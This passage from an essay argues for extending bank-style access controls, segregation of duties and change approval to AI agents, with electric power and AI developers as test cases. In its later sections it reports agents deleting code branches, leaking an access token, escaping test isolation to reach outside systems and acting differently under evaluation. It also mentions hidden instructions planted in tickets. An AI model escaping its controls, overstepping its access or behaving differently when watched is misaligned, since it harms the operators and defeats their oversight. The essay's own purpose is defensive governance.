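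The chain breaks if the coding agent skips the second step and copies its own token to the test agent. Everything still works, but the test system logs the coding agent's name, and nobody may know that the test agent existed. ASD warns that operators can't always see when agents start other agents. NIST recommends an existing technique that ties each token to a secret key only the rightful holder has, so a copied token is useless by itself.

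Even a complete list of names omits what each agent asked the next one to do. The developer might write "stop the double payments", which the coding agent passes on as "make sure no payment goes out twice". A third agent responds by switching off retries. Every token is valid and every agent has followed its instructions, but customers' payments no longer arrive. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by a standards group, makes a related distinction between what a system can do and what it has a legitimate right to do. It adds that a system can stay within its authority and still do harm if someone defined that authority badly.

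ASD describes a mistaken payment that results from many small decisions by planning, retrieval and execution agents, each with a limited task. The logs are scattered across systems and full of repetitive text. An investigator can't easily find the faulty step by running the agents again, because they may act differently the second time. DORA's technical standard does not specifically require a record of which agent instructed which.

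Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, have asked NIST to address this. According to Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, they want organisations to be able to audit the terms of each delegation and distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. The bank would then have to keep the instructions from every handover as well as the tokens. Tobin South, lead editor of a white paper on agents and access management, says delegated authority is one of the complex long-term questions raised by highly autonomous agents.

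### Electric power as a test

US power companies already have access rules, so they are a good test of whether the bank rules would add anything. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become binding in the United States when the federal energy regulator approves them. Regional bodies audit the companies, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

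The standards focus on computer systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. They therefore cover an agent that patches control room servers, but not one in the billing department. Most of the provisions below apply only to systems that NERC ranks as having a medium or high impact on the grid.

| Subject | What NERC CIP requires | Closest bank rule | What it means for an agent |
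|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing access | Remove a departing person's remote and physical access within 24 hours | DORA: withdraw access "without undue delay" | An agent never departs, so the 24 hours never start |
| Reviewing access | Confirm every quarter that individuals with access have authorisation; check accounts' rights every 15 months | DORA: update rights every 6 or 12 months | The quarterly check covers people; short-lived agents can miss both checks |
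| Remote access | Multi-factor authentication when a person connects; a way to see and cut off vendors' sessions, including sessions between systems | New York: multi-factor authentication for any individual | The company must be able to cut off a vendor's agent, but its own agent may avoid the login rule |
| Changes | Authorise changes to a system's configuration; on the most critical systems, look for unauthorised ones every 35 days | OSFI: find and correct departures from an approved baseline | An agent could make a change and reverse it between two checks |

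Banks could usefully copy the power sector's rule on vendors' sessions, which suits agents better than the bank equivalents. A power company must be able to cut off a vendor's session on important systems, whether a person or a program is connected. DORA leaves banks to negotiate the right to cut off a vendor's agent.

Power companies could copy the independent approval of changes required by Article 17 of DORA's technical standard. The CIP standards require someone to authorise a change but don't expressly require that person to be independent of whoever makes it. An engineer who has an agent patch a control room server could therefore authorise the agent's work himself, which Article 17 would not allow.

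A power company also can't undo a blackout, whereas a bank can often ask for a mistaken payment back. In August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility failed without the operators noticing, which contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people. Power companies therefore have more reason to follow ASD's advice literally and keep agents away from control systems. Agents could still prepare patches on a test system for engineers to install.

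### AI developers as a test

AI developers are a harder test of the bank rules, because their agents work on the code and systems used to build the next agents. Their published rules for staff resemble those at banks. In 2024, OpenAI described an internal service that grants staff access to sensitive resources for a limited time and may require approval from several people. These resources include model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. OpenAI used its own models to suggest narrower access roles to staff but left the decision to people. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights and that it had tightened its change management. Before internal software runs in production, Google checks that it has been properly reviewed and authorised.

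These rules mostly concern what people may do. Google's security staff set out three principles for AI agents in 2025: every agent should have a clearly defined human controller, limited powers and observable actions. These principles are sensible, but a bank examiner would also want to know which accounts Google's own coding agents use.

Anthropic's March 2026 post on Claude Code's auto mode describes how its own agents have misbehaved. They had deleted branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a production database. The agents were apparently working with engineers' rights, as Kiro was at Amazon. Anthropic's classifier is meant to block such actions, but it doesn't remove the rights that let an agent attempt them.

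Agents also got beyond their intended limits during security tests in 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, points out that these cases differed. At the institute, the test environment worked as designed but let agents do more on the live internet than anyone had authorised. At OpenAI, models got around the controls that isolated them and reached other companies' systems. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*, presents Anthropic's disclosure as a warning to banks as well.

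Least privilege would have addressed the institute's problem, since an agent with no route to the internet can't do anything there. It would have done less to address OpenAI's, because banks designed their rules for account holders who mostly stay within their access rights, and they rely on monitoring to catch the few who don't. A model that searches for flaws in the controls is more like an intruder with inside access. A developer that tests such models needs several independent barriers around them, and alarms that they can't switch off.

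Copying the bank rules word for word would also protect the wrong systems. A bank keeps its valuable data in production. An AI developer's chat service counts as production, but its research cluster doesn't because it serves no customers, even though it may hold unreleased models. If a thief copies their weights, no backup or rollback can undo the loss. The developer should therefore control access to its research systems at least as strictly as a bank controls access to its payments database.

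Segregation of duties also needs to be applied in a new way at AI developers, where a coding agent may be able to edit the software that monitors agents or the tests used to decide whether a new model is safe. This is like letting a bank's programmer rewrite its fraud alarms. People who didn't launch the agent should approve any such change. A reviewing model from the same developer is a poor substitute for them, because models from one company tend to share mistakes.

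### Arguments for using the bank rules

ASD makes the broadest argument for using such rules in other sectors. It regards AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and wants organisations to manage them within their existing security frameworks, using "proven principles" such as identity management and defence in depth. Fisher and Galluzzo agree that most problems with agents' access are decades old. Harker similarly argues that bank examiners already have the tools they need.

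Some of the controls would work much the same way in any sector. If a hospital gives an agent its own account and removes its right to delete records, the database refuses the deletion just as a bank's would. Calling the controls "proven" slightly overstates the evidence, though. Banks have used them for decades, but the public evidence is mostly about failures, so nobody can say how many losses they have prevented.

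Many companies also have auditors who know how to test access. An auditor who can compare a list of developers with a list of release accounts needs little training to add agents to the first list. Judging an agent's behaviour is much harder. APRA found that many audit departments lacked the skills for it, and ASD warns that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. Auditors should therefore begin with an agent's rights, which don't depend on how it behaves during the audit.

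Older rules can also cover agents if their wording is general enough. The US health privacy rules of 2003 required hospitals to give access to electronic records only to "persons or software programs" with access rights. That wording covers AI agents because they are software programs, even though nobody had them in mind at the time. Rules about "staff" or "individuals" are harder to apply to agents, so a regulator that borrows from DORA or NERC should replace those words first.

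### Objections and replies

The bank rules work partly because supervisors enforce them. In the United States, the OCC has long kept teams of examiners at the largest banks, and a bank that persistently ignores its supervisor can ultimately lose its charter. A software company has no on-site examiners and no licence to lose, so the same rules could easily become an annual questionnaire.

PCI DSS is a partial substitute for bank supervision, because shops fear losing the right to take cards about as much as banks fear losing their charters. Large customers could put similar pressure on AI developers and cloud companies by refusing to buy from a supplier that won't let an auditor test its agents' access. These assessments are weaker than bank examinations because a company usually chooses and pays its own assessor. A bank doesn't choose its examiner, who can demand documents that an assessor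 never sees.

Cost is a serious objection for small companies. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that complying with Sarbanes-Oxley costs larger companies more but is a heavier burden on smaller ones. The payments patch passed through eight people, which is more than many start-ups employ. PocketOS probably could not have hired a change manager and a release engineer for its database.

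But small companies don't need the whole process. PocketOS would have been safe with a token that could only change web domains, and Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions now protects all its customers without any effort on their part. A commenter on Fisher and Galluzzo's post argued that bad habits persist because they are the fastest way to get an agent working, so the safe way has to be the easiest. For small companies, the default settings of cloud services therefore matter more than any rule addressed to the companies themselves, and regulators could start with those settings.

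Software companies also object that bank-style approval is slow. For *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim surveyed technology staff at many companies. Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released less often and took longer to recover from failures, but their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. This counts against the change advisory boards that Singapore's MAS expects banks to have. A survey can't prove that outside approval caused the delays, though, since companies with fragile systems may be more likely to require it.

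Forsgren and her co-authors still want a second person involved. They recommend that a colleague review each change and that an automated process test and release it, which satisfies the purpose of segregation of duties without a weekly meeting. Amazon, which releases software constantly, now requires peer review for production access at AWS. Other sectors could adopt this lighter version without the boards that banks use. However, when agents write most of the code, colleagues have far more changes to review.

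A deeper objection is that the rules were designed to guard against dishonest people. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley because executives had lied, and segregation of duties exists largely to stop theft. An agent has no use for stolen money and doesn't fear dismissal. Another reader of the NIST post concluded that identity and access management can't simply be extended to agents, because permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there.

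Access rules don't prevent mistakes made within a user's permissions, whether the user is an agent or a person. A payments clerk with the right to correct addresses can enter a wrong one, so banks also check the result. Fraud is still possible with agents, since a dishonest employee can instruct one and an outsider can hide instructions in a ticket. The bank controls least suited to agents are those that work through fear of punishment, such as background checks and signed policies. Other sectors can leave those out for agents, as long as they apply them to the people who launch the agents.
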